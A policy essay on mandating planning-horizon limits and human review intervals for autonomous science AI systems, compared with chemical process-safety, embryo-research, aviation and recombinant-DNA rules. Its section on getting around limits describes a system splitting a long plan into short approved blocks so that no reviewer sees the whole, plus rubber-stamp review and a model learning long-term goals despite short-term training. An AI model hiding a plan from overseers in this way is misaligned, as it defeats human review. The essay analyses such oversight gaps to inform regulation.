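| EU AI Act | Part of the voluntary code | Required for serious incidents | Outside evaluation of some models under the code |

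China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services for the public and don't cover institutions that only use the technology internally. Its trial rules on research ethics, from the same year, are more relevant to laboratories. They require outside experts to review a project before anyone develops a highly autonomous decision system for uses that could endanger safety or health. The review doesn't restrict how far ahead the finished system may plan.

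None of these laws caps a system's planning horizon or the time it may run unattended, and most don't cover small science companies. Osogami cites a rule of thumb that training a language model takes six operations per parameter for each token of training data. By that rule, a chemistry model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens would need about $8 \times 10^{22}$ operations, roughly 1/1,200 of the American threshold. A university's Bayesian optimiser isn't a general-purpose model. In Ginkgo's project with GPT-5, the developer's duties would fall on OpenAI, which trained the model. The California Legislature recognised that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future, which might require more legislation.

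Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the state's approach as building evidence for later regulation. That approach will produce little evidence about horizon limits, because developers don't have to disclose their outcome spans or review intervals.

Federal policy has been less favourable to state rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an executive order that directs agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". Conditions on federal funding suit laboratories better, because they could apply to a laboratory of any size, however little computing power it used. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* lists such conditions among the most promising existing powers for regulating AI.

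### How an inspector could check a limit

Lookahead depth is a software setting that a laboratory can change after an inspection, so it is safer to check which experiments the system chose. If the laboratory has to keep its data and a copy of its software for every round, an inspector can rerun the greedy rule on a sample of past rounds and compare the results with the actual choices. If 50 of 500 experiments differ from what the greedy rule would have chosen, an inspector who checks 30 at random has about a 96% chance of finding at least one of them. This method doesn't work if a language model chooses the experiments, because there is no formula to rerun.

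The evidence of an outcome span is in the developer's training records, which show what the developer rewarded and how long each training episode lasted. A laboratory that rents the model can't see these records. The Illinois auditors might be able to from 2028, if the developer's framework contained a limit for them to check. They would also need to know how overseers decided what to approve, because the MONA experiments showed that approval based on real outcomes can bring back the incentives a short span removes. Even then, the auditors would have verified only how the model was trained, not what it learned.

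Review intervals are the easiest to enforce. Each approval can include a name and a time, which an inspector can compare with the robot's log. The equipment could also lock until someone approves the next round. To cheat, a laboratory would have to falsify both sets of records or bypass the lock, which is riskier than changing a number in the code.

### How laboratories could get around it

A system can split a long plan into short pieces. Suppose the law allows 50 experiments between approvals and the system has a plan for 500. It submits the first 50 with a sensible explanation, gets approval and continues, using its notes to keep track of the plan between blocks. After ten approvals it has completed the whole plan, and no reviewer has seen more than a tenth of it at once.

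Erasing the system's memory at each approval would break the chain, but the system would also lose useful ideas it hadn't tested yet. The laboratory could instead require the system to submit its full plan and have reviewers compare every block with that plan. This would preserve most of the scientific benefit of long-term planning but give up part of the protection, since a reviewer may not see what is dangerous about a plan even with all 500 experiments listed.

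Reviewers can also approve plans without checking them carefully. Spending ten seconds on each of Ginkgo's 6,000 reactions in a round takes almost 17 hours. If only one reaction has a problem, a reviewer who reads 200 at random has about a 3% chance of seeing it. The signature looks the same in both cases, and a laboratory in a hurry has a reason to prefer the faster reviewer. A law could require reviewers from outside the project, and inspectors could test them by secretly adding a plan with a known fault to the queue.

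Moving abroad would help laboratories avoid a limit more than it helps AI developers avoid regulation. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that the state's law applies to models developed, deployed or operating in New York, so a developer that sells there can't escape the law by moving its offices. But a catalyst carries no trace of the system that found it, so a laboratory could do the search in a country without a limit and sell the result everywhere. It might not need to move its robots, because the planning software can run abroad and send experiments to a cloud laboratory one at a time.

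Cohen proposes restricting foreign developers' access to the necessary resources or signing treaties that include ways to verify compliance. Controls on advanced chips might slow a company that wants to train a frontier model, but they would hardly affect a laboratory that runs a small optimiser on an ordinary computer.

### Whether a mandate would be worth it

The best argument for a mandate is that it removes the relative disadvantage of accepting a limit. If both laboratories in the catalyst race obey it, neither falls behind the other because of it. But everyone who needs the catalyst has to wait about five months longer.

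Whether that delay is worthwhile depends on the danger. Cohen and Osogami are mainly worried about human extinction, which makes a delay of several months look small. But their arguments concern highly capable general agents, so they strengthen the case for limits on the companies that train such agents much more than the case for limits on a laboratory whose software can only choose catalysts.

A mandate can also favour established organisations. If a reviewer and the necessary records cost $150,000 a year, they take 15% of a $1 million laboratory's budget and 0.15% of a $100 million laboratory's. Under Osogami's scheme, the larger laboratory would also collect safety evidence faster and could qualify for longer runs first. Exempting small laboratories would solve this problem but leave some competitors without a limit, as a national law does with foreign laboratories.

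No single limit would suit every field. An hour of review per round would slow the dye robot far more than Ginkgo's laboratory, even though a mistake with food colouring is harmless. Osogami would set a separate limit for each type of agent, based on what it can do. Regulators would then have to judge the hazards of particular kinds of experiment, much as process-safety rules require chemical plants to assess their own hazards.

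## Process-safety rules in the chemical industry

Chemical companies have worked under process-safety rules for more than thirty years, and the rules have had to withstand much the same competitive pressure as a planning-horizon limit would. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases at plants that handle dangerous substances. These accidents are rarer than the falls and other small accidents that ordinary workplace safety deals with, but they can kill people outside the plant. A plant pays for prevention every day, though in most years it would have had no accident anyway.

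This makes it tempting to spend too little. Suppose a refinery manager cuts maintenance spending by $10 million a year, which raises the annual risk of a $1.6 billion accident from 1% to 2%. The added risk costs the company an average of $16 million a year, more than it saves. But during a three-year posting, the manager saves $30 million and has a 94% chance of seeing no accident. A laboratory director who lifts a planning-horizon limit to meet a deadline makes a similar bet.

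### The Texas City explosion

In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates such accidents, published its full account in the *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007). Workers were restarting a unit when flammable liquid overfilled a tower. The liquid escaped into a disposal drum with a stack open to the air and quickly overfilled that too. It then shot out of the stack, and the vapour exploded. All 15 people killed were in or near work trailers, some only 121 feet from the drum.

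Cost-cutting by Amoco, the previous owner, in the 1990s and then by BP left the refinery "vulnerable to a catastrophe", according to CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels*. Soon after the two companies merged, BP ordered a 25% cut in fixed spending at its refineries, CBS News reported. Dittrick (2007), in *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*, adds that BP's internal audits and reports had already identified many of the problems. BP disputed that budget cuts had harmed safety, and a spokesman said in EHS Today's *CSB* that the company's investigation had not named funding as a root cause.

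The refinery was already subject to a process-safety standard from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), but OSHA concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates. Convenience Store News' *BP, OSHA Get 'F' in Government's Final Report* quotes the board's finding that this drew attention away from less frequent catastrophes. A regulator of autonomous science systems could make the same mistake by choosing which systems to inspect by counting spills and broken robots, because a system that rarely breaks anything could still carry out a long, dangerous plan.

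OSHA fined BP a record $21 million, and the company set aside $1.6 billion to settle claims, according to the NZ Herald. The amount set aside was about 76 times the fine, so BP paid for a good part of the harm. If the board is right about the cuts, the prospect of such a bill didn't prevent them. In the catalyst race, a laboratory kept its horizon limit if the private harm it avoided exceeded its gain from defecting. Texas City suggests that managers may give that harm too little weight, even when it is large and their own auditors have warned them.

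### What the rules require

The US rules also followed disasters. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and in 1989 an explosion at a plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23. Congress responded in 1990 by ordering two sets of rules. OSHA issued its process safety management standard in 1992 to protect workers. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) followed in 1996 with the Risk Management Program, which also protects the people and environment around a plant.

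The EPA's latest proposal to revise the programme, EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), explains how it works. For the plants with the most duties, the main steps are:

1. The company checks whether any process holds more than a threshold quantity of a listed substance. For hydrogen fluoride, a very toxic chemical that some refineries use to make petrol, the threshold is 1,000 pounds.
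2. A team carries out a process hazard analysis, which works through what could go wrong and recommends safeguards. The company may decline a recommendation but must record why.
3. Before altering the process, the company reviews the effects on safety. This is called management of change.
4. Every three years, the company audits its own compliance and records how it will correct any failings.
5. The company sends the EPA a plan with a worst-case scenario and its accidents over the past five years.

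Plants with simpler processes have fewer duties and are exempt from management-of-change requirements. Requirements are minimal for plants whose worst-case accident would not reach a school, hospital or other public place and that have had no recent accident with off-site effects.

Management of change would be easy to adapt to autonomous science systems. Putting trailers near the drum at Texas City placed people in the vapour's path without altering any pipe or valve. Raising an optimiser's lookahead from one experiment to five is an equally small change, and a laboratory could make it without anyone asking what the longer plans might lead to. A required review would at least leave a record of who made the change and why.

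A company may still exceed the threshold and store any amount of hydrogen fluoride if it takes on the duties that come with the quantity. The closest equivalent would be a rule that lets a laboratory plan any number of experiments ahead but requires a hazard analysis beyond, say, five. A horizon limit is stricter because it is a cap, and it has more in common with inherently safer design.

### Removing a hazard instead of guarding against it

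An inherently safer design reduces the hazard itself. The EPA lists four ways to do this: use less of a dangerous substance, replace it with a safer one, use it under milder conditions, or simplify the process. After Texas City, BP pledged to eliminate the type of disposal equipment that had failed and to keep trailers out of hazardous areas. The EPA ranks other safeguards below inherently safer design, with those that depend on people following a procedure in last place. The same ranking can be applied to an autonomous science system:

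| Kind of safeguard, from most to least preferred | Chemical plant | Autonomous science system |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safer design | Less of a toxic substance on site | A model trained with a short outcome span |
| Passive | A blast wall | A robot that cannot reach dangerous materials |
| Active | An alarm that detects a leak | Software that stops a suspicious run |
| Procedural | A start-up checklist | Human approval at each review interval |

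A review interval therefore belongs to the weakest group, because it works only if the reviewer pays attention. A cap on lookahead can fall at either end of the table. If the software has no code for planning more than one step ahead, the cap resembles a small tank. If the software can plan ten steps ahead and the laboratory has set it to one, someone in a hurry can still use the full ten. That cap is more like an instruction to fill a large tank only partway, which the EPA counts as a procedure.

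Training a model only on short-term rewards is a less dependable safeguard than storing less of a hazardous chemical. A chemical that isn't on the site can't leak there, but Hubinger and colleagues warned that a model trained this way may still learn a long-term goal.

### Why industry opposes compulsory redesign

Companies often choose safer designs when they build something new, but they object when a government makes them redesign a plant that already works. Several refineries use safer alternatives to hydrogen fluoride, but replacing or modifying an existing unit can cost between $50 million and $900 million, according to estimates the EPA collected. Accidents at refineries with hydrogen fluoride units caused an average of $31.8 million in recorded damage per refinery between 2014 and 2023, so even the cheapest conversion costs more than ten years of average damage. A refinery that paid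 for one would also compete with others that hadn't. The recorded damage doesn't include a large cloud of hydrogen fluoride drifting over a city, and preventing that is the main reason to convert.

SOCMA (2022), a trade association of specialty chemical manufacturers, argued that accidents were already declining and that 97% of covered facilities had not had one. It wanted the EPA to enforce the existing rules instead of burdening everyone with new ones. The 97% is weaker evidence than it seems, because accidents are rare at any one facility. In 2023 there were 81 reportable accidents at 11,510 facilities, or about 0.7 per hundred. If every facility had that risk each year, about 97% would go five years without an accident. A few years without an accident is therefore little evidence that a plant is safer than its neighbours. It would be even weaker evidence that a laboratory was safe running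 its systems without a horizon limit, if the danger is rare.

Another objection is that a redesign can move a risk instead of removing it. A new chemical may bring hazards that nobody on the site has dealt with before, and a plant that stores less may need more deliveries, each of which could cause a spill. A horizon limit could have similar side effects. A laboratory waiting for approvals might buy more robots, or use an outside language model for planning that its own system is not allowed to do.

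New Jersey and Contra Costa County in California take a middle course. New Jersey requires plants that hold extremely hazardous substances to review inherently safer options and explain why they reject any as infeasible, but doesn't require them to adopt one. Contra Costa, which has several oil refineries, requires companies to adopt safer systems as far as feasible. Companies can dispute what is feasible under both rules, and a company under pressure to cut costs will argue that fewer safety measures are feasible. Applied to a horizon limit, the New Jersey approach would require a laboratory to explain in writing why it needs to plan more than one experiment ahead.

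### Tightened twice and not yet applied

In April 2013 an explosion at a fertiliser facility in West, Texas, killed 15 people, most of them first responders, as the Mercatus Center recounts. President Obama ordered a review of chemical safety, and a series of reversals followed. Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, a law firm's history of the rule, and the EPA's 2026 proposal describe who pressed for each change:

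| Date | What the EPA did | Who pressed for it |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Told refineries, chemical plants and paper mills to study safer technology; required outside audits after an accident | The Obama administration, after the West explosion |
| December 2019 | Rescinded both requirements | Petitioners against the 2017 rule, including industry groups |
| March 2024 | Restored the safer-technology study for refineries and chemical plants, and told some of them to adopt at least one safeguard; restored outside audits after an accident, whatever the industry | The Biden administration, with support from unions and advocacy groups |
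| February 2026 | Proposed to drop the safer-technology duties for existing plants and to drop or narrow outside audits | The Trump administration and a coalition of industry groups |

Thirteen states, the Arizona legislature and industry groups also challenged the 2024 rule in court. In January 2025, ten days after President Trump took office, the industry coalition asked the EPA to shut down its public database of covered plants and to correct the provisions on safer technology, outside audits and public information. The 2026 proposal would largely meet these requests, but it would keep the database and remove its map. The EPA knew of no new evidence that publishing such data leads to crime.

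The proposal would save companies between $235 million and $242 million a year. The requirement to adopt a safeguard is by far the largest cost in the 2024 rule, at $168.7 million a year, or an average of about $255,000 for each of the 662 facilities it covers. Outside audits cost at most $7.5 million a year in total. If horizon limits followed this pattern, checking compliance would cost much less than complying.

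The EPA now argues that the duty to adopt a safeguard isn't worth its cost. Accidents at the facilities concerned caused an average of $277.6 million in recorded damage a year, so the duty would have to prevent about 60% of that damage to pay for itself. But this average covers only ten years and leaves out some kinds of harm. One more accident like BP's, with $1.6 billion in claims, would raise the average to about $438 million a year and lower the required reduction to 39%. A calculation based on past damage depends heavily on whether the period included a rare disaster. The same calculation for loss of control over an AI system would put the benefit of any precaution at zero until the first disaster.

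According to the proposal, recent data also have not shown that the 2024 requirements reduce accidents. The data could hardly show this yet, because companies don't have to comply with most of the requirements until May 2027. The 2017 rule also required companies to study safer technology, with compliance dates in 2021 or later, but the EPA rescinded that requirement in 2019. The federal government has therefore twice told existing plants to study safer technology, and no compliance date has yet arrived. A company that redesigned a process early would have spent money that its rivals may never have to spend. Laboratories might likewise ignore a horizon limit with a distant starting date if they expected the next government to repeal it.

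Environmental groups oppose the proposal. Earthjustice's *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention* counts more than 2,800 incidents at covered facilities since 2004, with 113 deaths and $6.74 billion in property damage. In August 2026 the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule later that year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026). The Office of Management and Budget's *View Rule* still listed the rule as a proposal in October, and the EPA had not issued a final version by early December. If the EPA misses the May 2027 deadline, companies will have to comply with requirements it wants to abolish.

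### Whether the rules reduced accidents

Under the rules, reportable accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023. The number of registered facilities also fell, so the rate per facility had a smaller drop, about 41%. EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* for the 2024 rule called the existing programme effective but supported further requirements because major accidents continued. In 2026 the agency cited the decline as a sign that many plants didn't need further requirements. Neither argument establishes what caused the decline, since better equipment or the closure of old plants could have had the same effect.

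Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School studied an earlier period and found that accidents became less frequent at about 10,000 facilities that the rule had covered continuously since it began, as summarised in EPA's *Accident Epidemiology*. Because they followed the same facilities, the decline can't be explained by dangerous plants leaving the programme. It is more impressive because economic activity and hazard levels at the plants rose over the same decade. However, every facility studied was subject to the rule, so there was no comparison group to show what would have happened without it. An earlier paper from the same project, *Drivers of accident preparedness and safety*, used accident histories from 1994 to 2000 and called its assessment of the rule preliminary.

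Accident rates in New Jersey and other places with their own rules are only weak evidence of whether such rules work. In 2019 the EPA found that accident rates were no lower where state or local rules resembled the federal duty to study safer technology, and concluded that a national duty would probably not work. It withdrew that reasoning three years later because New Jersey had only zero to two accidents a year in the relevant industries, which is indeed too few to support it. Suppose New Jersey could expect ten accidents in ten years without its rule, and the rule prevented three. Chance alone would produce seven or fewer accidents about 22% of the time, so a real reduction of 30% could easily go unnoticed.

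The EPA has no data showing that outside auditors improve compliance more than a company's own auditors do. One of its two options for 2026 would keep outside audits for ten years at facilities with two accidents in five years, and collect data on whether the audits help. This would be a useful model for horizon limits, where nobody has data either, if regulators could find something other than two accidents to trigger the requirement.

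The core rules have probably prevented some accidents, since the accident rate fell at the same facilities over a long period, but the size of the effect is unknown. Thirty years of experience at more than 10,000 facilities hasn't been enough to establish how well the rules prevent explosions, so regulators shouldn't expect accident statistics to show whether a planning-horizon limit works. They would have to justify the limit with tests on the autonomous systems.

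### Staying below the threshold

A quantity threshold gives companies a reason to stay just under it. A facility whose only covered process falls below the threshold leaves the programme and must deregister within six months, according to EPA's *Updating RMP if substance no longer held in excess of threshold quantity*. The number of registered facilities fell by 886, or about 7%, between 2014 and 2023. Some may have closed or stopped using the chemical, and others may have cut their stocks to escape the rule. The EPA collects little information when a facility leaves, and its register doesn't cover facilities below the threshold, so these figures can't show how many are just under it. The agency now proposes to ask departing facilities how they made their processes safer, but answering would be voluntary.

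For chemicals, this kind of avoidance can be beneficial. A plant that cuts its hydrogen fluoride from 5,000 pounds to 900 escapes the rule, but it also has 82% less to leak. The Wharton researchers found that the areas a worst-case toxic release could reach had shrunk, which is consistent with such reductions. A threshold on planning wouldn't work as well, because a laboratory could avoid it without reducing the danger. If a law required approval after 50 experiments, the laboratory could stop its system at 49 and continue the same plan in a new run.

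### How far the comparison holds

Chemical accidents are hard to overlook. In May 2026 a tank near Los Angeles threatened to explode and forced 50,000 residents to evacuate, according to LA School Report's *Gutting EPA Rules on Toxic Chemicals Puts Millions of Schoolkids at Risk* (2026). Such disasters led to the original safety rules and to the attempt to tighten them after 2013. No disaster comparable to Bhopal has built support for horizon limits. Smaller incidents can also move companies to act, as the AI break-ins of 2026 did, but companies responded with pauses and evaluations rather than shorter planning horizons. If the worst harm is a permanent loss of control, adopting a rule only after the first disaster would be too late.

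The people at risk from a chemical accident also live near the plant, and researchers can identify them, as *Disproportionate Environmental Risks* does for US communities. Those neighbours vote, which helps to explain why a county with refineries could adopt stricter rules than the federal government. An autonomous science system that escaped control could harm people anywhere, so no town has a special reason to insist on a planning-horizon limit for a nearby laboratory. The town may even prefer the jobs that a faster laboratory brings.

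Insurers can price chemical accidents because there have been thousands of them. They could also insure a laboratory against ruined batches or a fire started by a robot, and might offer a lower premium for a shorter review interval. But they have no record of losses of control to base a price on, and a disaster that affected everyone would ruin the insurer too. So the private incentive to keep a planning-horizon limit would come mostly from ordinary accidents, which are a poor reason to restrict long plans.

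An inspector can measure a tank, but may need the laboratory's past decisions or the developer's training records to check a planning horizon. The EPA's preferred approach, which focuses on plants that have accidents, depends on knowing which plants those are. It would miss a laboratory that had secretly lifted its limit but had not yet had an accident.

Process-safety rules meet most of the conditions that should help a costly precaution survive, and their core has survived. The 2026 proposal would keep hazard analysis, management of change and regular self-audits, which let a company decide how to run its plant as long as it can explain its decisions. The requirement that existing plants adopt a safer design has met far more resistance, although it applied to only 662 facilities. A rule that makes laboratories analyse and record how far ahead their systems plan therefore has a better chance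 of lasting than a fixed cap. It would also give less protection, since a laboratory could write a careful analysis and still let its systems plan as far ahead as before.

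## Limits on research and aviation that were later relaxed

A horizon limit is a fixed number, and chemical companies have resisted fixed requirements more than duties to analyse and explain. Other fields have had fixed limits for decades. Scientists may grow a human embryo for only a set number of days, airliners with two engines must stay within a certain flying time of an airport, and US grant recipients once had to avoid whole classes of genetic experiment. In each case somebody stood to gain from exceeding the limit, and a regulator or professional body eventually loosened at least part of it.

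### Fourteen days for a human embryo

The birth of the first IVF baby, Louise Brown, in 1978 showed that doctors could create human embryos outside the body, which also made them available for research. A US government ethics board cautiously supported such research in 1979, on condition that nobody kept an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days. At the time it was hard to keep one alive at all, and 14 days seemed like more than enough, according to *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?*

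A British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended the same limit in 1984. Hansard (1984), the record of debates in Parliament, describes it as "an absolute limit of 14 days after fertilisation". The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* made the limit law. No licence can authorise keeping an embryo after it develops the primitive streak, a band of cells that marks where the body's main axis will form. The Act presumes that the streak has appeared by the end of 14 days, counted from the day the egg and sperm are mixed and excluding any time the embryo is in storage.

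The 14-day limit has some basis in biology. The nervous system has not begun to form before then, and the embryo can no longer split into twins afterwards. Clark, Brivanlou and colleagues (2021), in *Human embryo research, stem cell-derived embryo models and in vitro gametogenesis*, call the number somewhat arbitrary, but *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* argues that it is not. Warnock cared more about having a definite number than about which number it was. In PET's *Baroness Mary Warnock interview on the 14-day rule*, she said the law got through Parliament only because it set a number of days beyond which keeping an embryo alive would be a crime. PET, the Progress Educational Trust, is a British charity that favours a longer limit.

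For a quarter of a century, the Act's 14-day limit had almost no effect on embryologists' work, because the embryos they cultured died after about seven days. In May 2016, teams in Britain and the United States reported embryos that had lived for 12 to 13 days. Both teams ended their experiments before the limit, the British team because the law required it and the American team because it was following an international norm.

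This is encouraging for anyone who hopes scientists will keep a limit voluntarily, but the two teams were hardly rivals. *Human embryos cultured in vitro to 14 days* describes how Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz's group taught its method to a member of the American laboratory so that others could check the findings. Cheating would also have been pointless, because a paper on embryo development has to state how old the embryos were, whereas a paper on a new catalyst can leave out how far ahead the software planned.

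*The beginning of becoming a human* notes that every published experiment stopped at the limit, and that at least one article each year since 2016 has proposed moving it.

### The guidelines change before the law

The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) sets guidelines that many laboratories follow. In the same month as the two experiments, it listed growing embryos past 14 days as a prohibited activity. *The change of definitions in a multidisciplinary landscape* gives the society's reasons: such experiments had no convincing scientific purpose, were ethically troubling or broke the law in many countries.

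In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed growing human embryos beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited research. Clark and colleagues, who served on the working group behind the change, debated it for 14 months. Most wanted a longer limit and some disagreed, but all eventually accepted the removal. Other researchers had by then reported growing monkey embryos for up to 21 days, so it seemed possible to grow human embryos that long too. Supporters of the change pointed to the gap in knowledge about development between the second and fourth weeks. Those who wanted to wait replied that scientists had only just gained access to the second week and should first show the public what they had learned under the original 14-day compromise.

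The new guidelines allow a laboratory to grow embryos past day 14 only if the public in its country broadly supports such research and the law permits it. A specialised committee must also agree that the scientific aim justifies the extra days and that the project uses as few embryos as possible.

None of these conditions requires proof that a longer limit is safe, because the objection was mainly about the embryo's moral status, which no experiment can measure. The case for relaxing the limit therefore rested on what scientists might learn and what the public would accept. A planning-horizon limit is meant to prevent harm, so evidence of safety should count for more in deciding whether to relax it, if anyone can collect that evidence.

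Britain's regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, decided in November 2024 to recommend a longer limit on human embryo research. PET's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* reports that researchers would apply case by case, up to a maximum of 28 days. Changing the number of days in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act wouldn't be enough, because the ban starts when the primitive streak appears if that happens sooner.

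Rivalry between countries was part of the argument. The HFEA said its proposals would help maintain the UK's position as a place where innovation can flourish, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent advisory body, warned that a failure to update the Act could erode the country's competitive edge. In PET's *NCOB director calls for modernisation of embryo and fertility research regulations*, the council's director, Danielle Hamm, worried about "falling behind". But the HFEA also gave scientific reasons, and its chief executive said in *HFEA chief executive Peter Thompson on the special status of the embryo* that the fact that something is possible is not a sufficient reason to change the law. Because the same officials gave both motives, and each makes the other easier to defend, nobody can tell from these statements which mattered more.

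The opponents have had some success. The campaign group Right To Life UK accuses the HFEA of ignoring overwhelming opposition in its own consultation, while the HFEA found evidence that the public would support an extension under robust regulation. Both could be right, because people who answer consultations are rarely typical of the public. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics brought together more than 100 people broadly representative of the population to discuss the question, and in early December 2026 its *Public dialogue* was still asking whether it was time to revisit the rule.

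The Netherlands has moved just as slowly. In 2023 its Health Council recommended raising the limit on embryo research from 14 to 28 days, but the government wants a public dialogue first, which is expected in 2027 according to PET's *The Dutch Embryo Act at a crossroads*. In November 2026 the Dutch Senate voted 38 to 35 to let scientists create embryos for research, ending a ban that lawmakers had called temporary in 2002. The new law keeps the 14-day limit, according to 24 Horas' *Países Bajos autoriza creación de embriones humanos para investigación* (2026).

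The professional guideline has changed in the ten years since the limit began to matter, but the two laws haven't. According to Nuffield, embryos that might have lived longer now die because of the law. PET argues that this wastes a precious resource donated by patients.

### Embryo models and the limits of a clock

Meanwhile, scientists have also become able to study early development by making stem cells organise themselves into structures that resemble parts of an embryo, or nearly all of one. These embryo models don't come from fertilisation, so a time limit counted from fertilisation can't be applied to them. Laboratories can also produce them in large numbers and modify them more easily than embryos.

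Clark and colleagues decided that the 14-day rule should not apply to embryo models made from stem cells. The most complete models need a full review, and scientists should keep them only for the minimum time their experiment requires. No model may be placed in a human or animal womb.

Countries have treated this gap differently. In Britain the models fall outside the Act, and scientists have had a voluntary code since 2024. Australia interpreted its law to cover them, which Nuffield says effectively halted the research there. A Dutch bill would apply the 14-day limit to any model that could be expected to develop like an ordinary embryo through the stage after the streak appears.

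A cap on lookahead could miss a network that learned to plan during training, just as a limit on embryo research can miss embryo models. Using embryo models may be a better outcome than breaking the limit, since many people find them less objectionable. But a trained network that plans far ahead is no safer than an optimiser that does so explicitly, and inspectors would find it harder to examine.

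### Sixty minutes from an airport

In 1953 US regulators required airliners with two or three engines to stay within 60 minutes' flight of a suitable airport, measured at their speed with one engine out. Piston engines failed often, and a twin-engine plane that lost one had only the other to land safely with. The limit resembles a review interval, since both restrict how long a machine may operate out of reach of help.

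At first few twin-engine aircraft had the range to cross an ocean, so the rule mostly affected shorter routes over water or wilderness. Jet engines proved much more reliable, and regulators exempted three-engine jets in 1964. By the early 1980s Boeing's 767 and Airbus's A300 could fly long distances on two engines, burning less fuel than larger aircraft with three or four. The rule then forced airlines to take detours or use larger aircraft than they needed. Boeing and the airlines pressed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to change it, although Lynn Helms, its administrator from 1981 to 1984, reportedly firmly opposed sending twins across oceans.

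In 1985, the FAA's Advisory Circular 120-42 allowed twin-engine planes to fly up to 120 minutes from an airport, and in 1988 the FAA raised the limit to 180 minutes. A 2007 regulation opened the way to longer times, and some aircraft are now approved for 330 minutes or more. These rules are known as ETOPS, originally short for extended-range twin-engine operations.

Each step required engines to be more reliable. The main figure is the rate of in-flight shutdowns across all aircraft of a type. If each engine shuts down at a rate of $\lambda$ per hour, independently of the other, the chance of losing both on a flight of $T$ hours is at most about

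$$2T\lambda \times \lambda D$$

where $D$ is the longest permitted diversion in hours. The first factor is the chance that either engine stops, and the second is the chance that the remaining one stops before the aircraft lands. This gives the following results for a seven-hour flight that is always as far from an airport as the rule allows:

| Longest diversion | Maximum shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Chance of losing both engines |
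|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 7 in 100 million |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 1.7 in 100 million |
| 330 minutes | 0.01 | 0.8 in 100 million |

The permitted diversion nearly tripled, but the calculated risk fell by about nine-tenths, because the shutdown rate enters the formula twice.

The calculation fails if one cause stops both engines. In August 2001 an Air Transat Airbus A330 with 306 people on board ran out of fuel over the Atlantic because of a leak that followed a maintenance error. Both engines stopped, and the pilots glided to the Azores. To guard against shared causes, ETOPS also covers maintenance, fuel, electrical power and fire protection. One common precaution is to keep the same mechanic from working on both engines before a flight.

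At first, airlines normally had to fly an aircraft for a year before they could get approval for 120-minute diversions, and for another year at 120 minutes before they could get 180. Boeing didn't want to wait that long with the 777, so it designed the aircraft for long flights from the start and tested it far more than usual, including 3,000 simulated flights on an engine and 1,000 flight cycles on an aircraft. The FAA approved 180 minutes before the 777 carried its first passengers in 1995, while European regulators initially allowed only 120.

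Commercial rivalry clearly created the demand for ETOPS and influenced its timing. Boeing's customers wanted a 777 that could cross oceans as soon as it entered service, and Boeing was competing with Airbus to supply them. The FAA could still refuse approval by citing the published reliability targets. Rivalry also produced some scrutiny, since Airbus sold the four-engine A340 and advertised it as reassuring for people over the middle of the Pacific.

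### A pause that mattered immediately

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources, often to put a gene from one organism into another. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with it. They were particularly worried about bacteria that might acquire resistance to antibiotics, make toxins or carry DNA from tumour viruses.

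Unlike the embryo limit, this one stopped experiments that laboratories could already do. As far as anyone knows, the laboratories complied, but they knew that a conference would soon reconsider it, and they had to wait only seven months. About 140 scientists and others met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to its estimated risk, while a few kinds of experiment would remain off limits.

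The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued guidelines for recombinant DNA research in June 1976. They ranked laboratories from P1, with ordinary good practice, to P4, with airlocks and sealed cabinets, and required weakened bacteria for riskier work. Institutions that broke the rules could lose their grants. The guidelines did not bind private companies, though many said they would comply, partly because Congress was considering laws that would have covered everyone. Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines binding on companies as well as universities in 1977.

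The race to produce human insulin in bacteria soon put the guidelines under pressure. At the University of California, San Francisco, researchers cloned the rat insulin gene in early 1977 using a carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the clones, repeated the work with an approved carrier, and still published first. A Harvard team that wanted to clone the human gene needed a P4 laboratory, so it took its materials to a military research site at Porton Down in England, but because of contamination it cloned the rat gene by mistake. The young company Genentech and its academic partners built the human gene chemically, which avoided the strict rules for natural human DNA, and in 1978 they became the first to produce human insulin in bacteria.

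Genentech broke no rules, and its method may well have been safer, since the researchers knew exactly which DNA they had made. But the guidelines slowed Genentech less than its rivals. A horizon limit could similarly determine which laboratory wins if one has a planning method that the limit doesn't cover.

The NIH greatly relaxed its guidelines in December 1978 and again several times over the next few years. Specialists who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 had already concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, whatever DNA it received. The NIH also tested the danger directly by exposing mice to bacteria that carried the DNA of a mouse tumour virus. In the first tests, the mice did not catch the virus. The results were published in March 1979, after the first large relaxation, although officials may have heard of them earlier.

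Scientists also wanted to get on with their work, biotechnology was becoming an industry, and Americans feared that Europe would get ahead. The sequence of events doesn't show how much these pressures, rather than the evidence, led to the relaxation. By 1978 researchers had done many experiments without any known illness, which was more reassuring about common accidents than rare ones. In 1982 the NIH considered making the guidelines voluntary but kept them compulsory for grant recipients, with even fewer restrictions. They are still a condition of NIH funding, although most of the original limits are gone.

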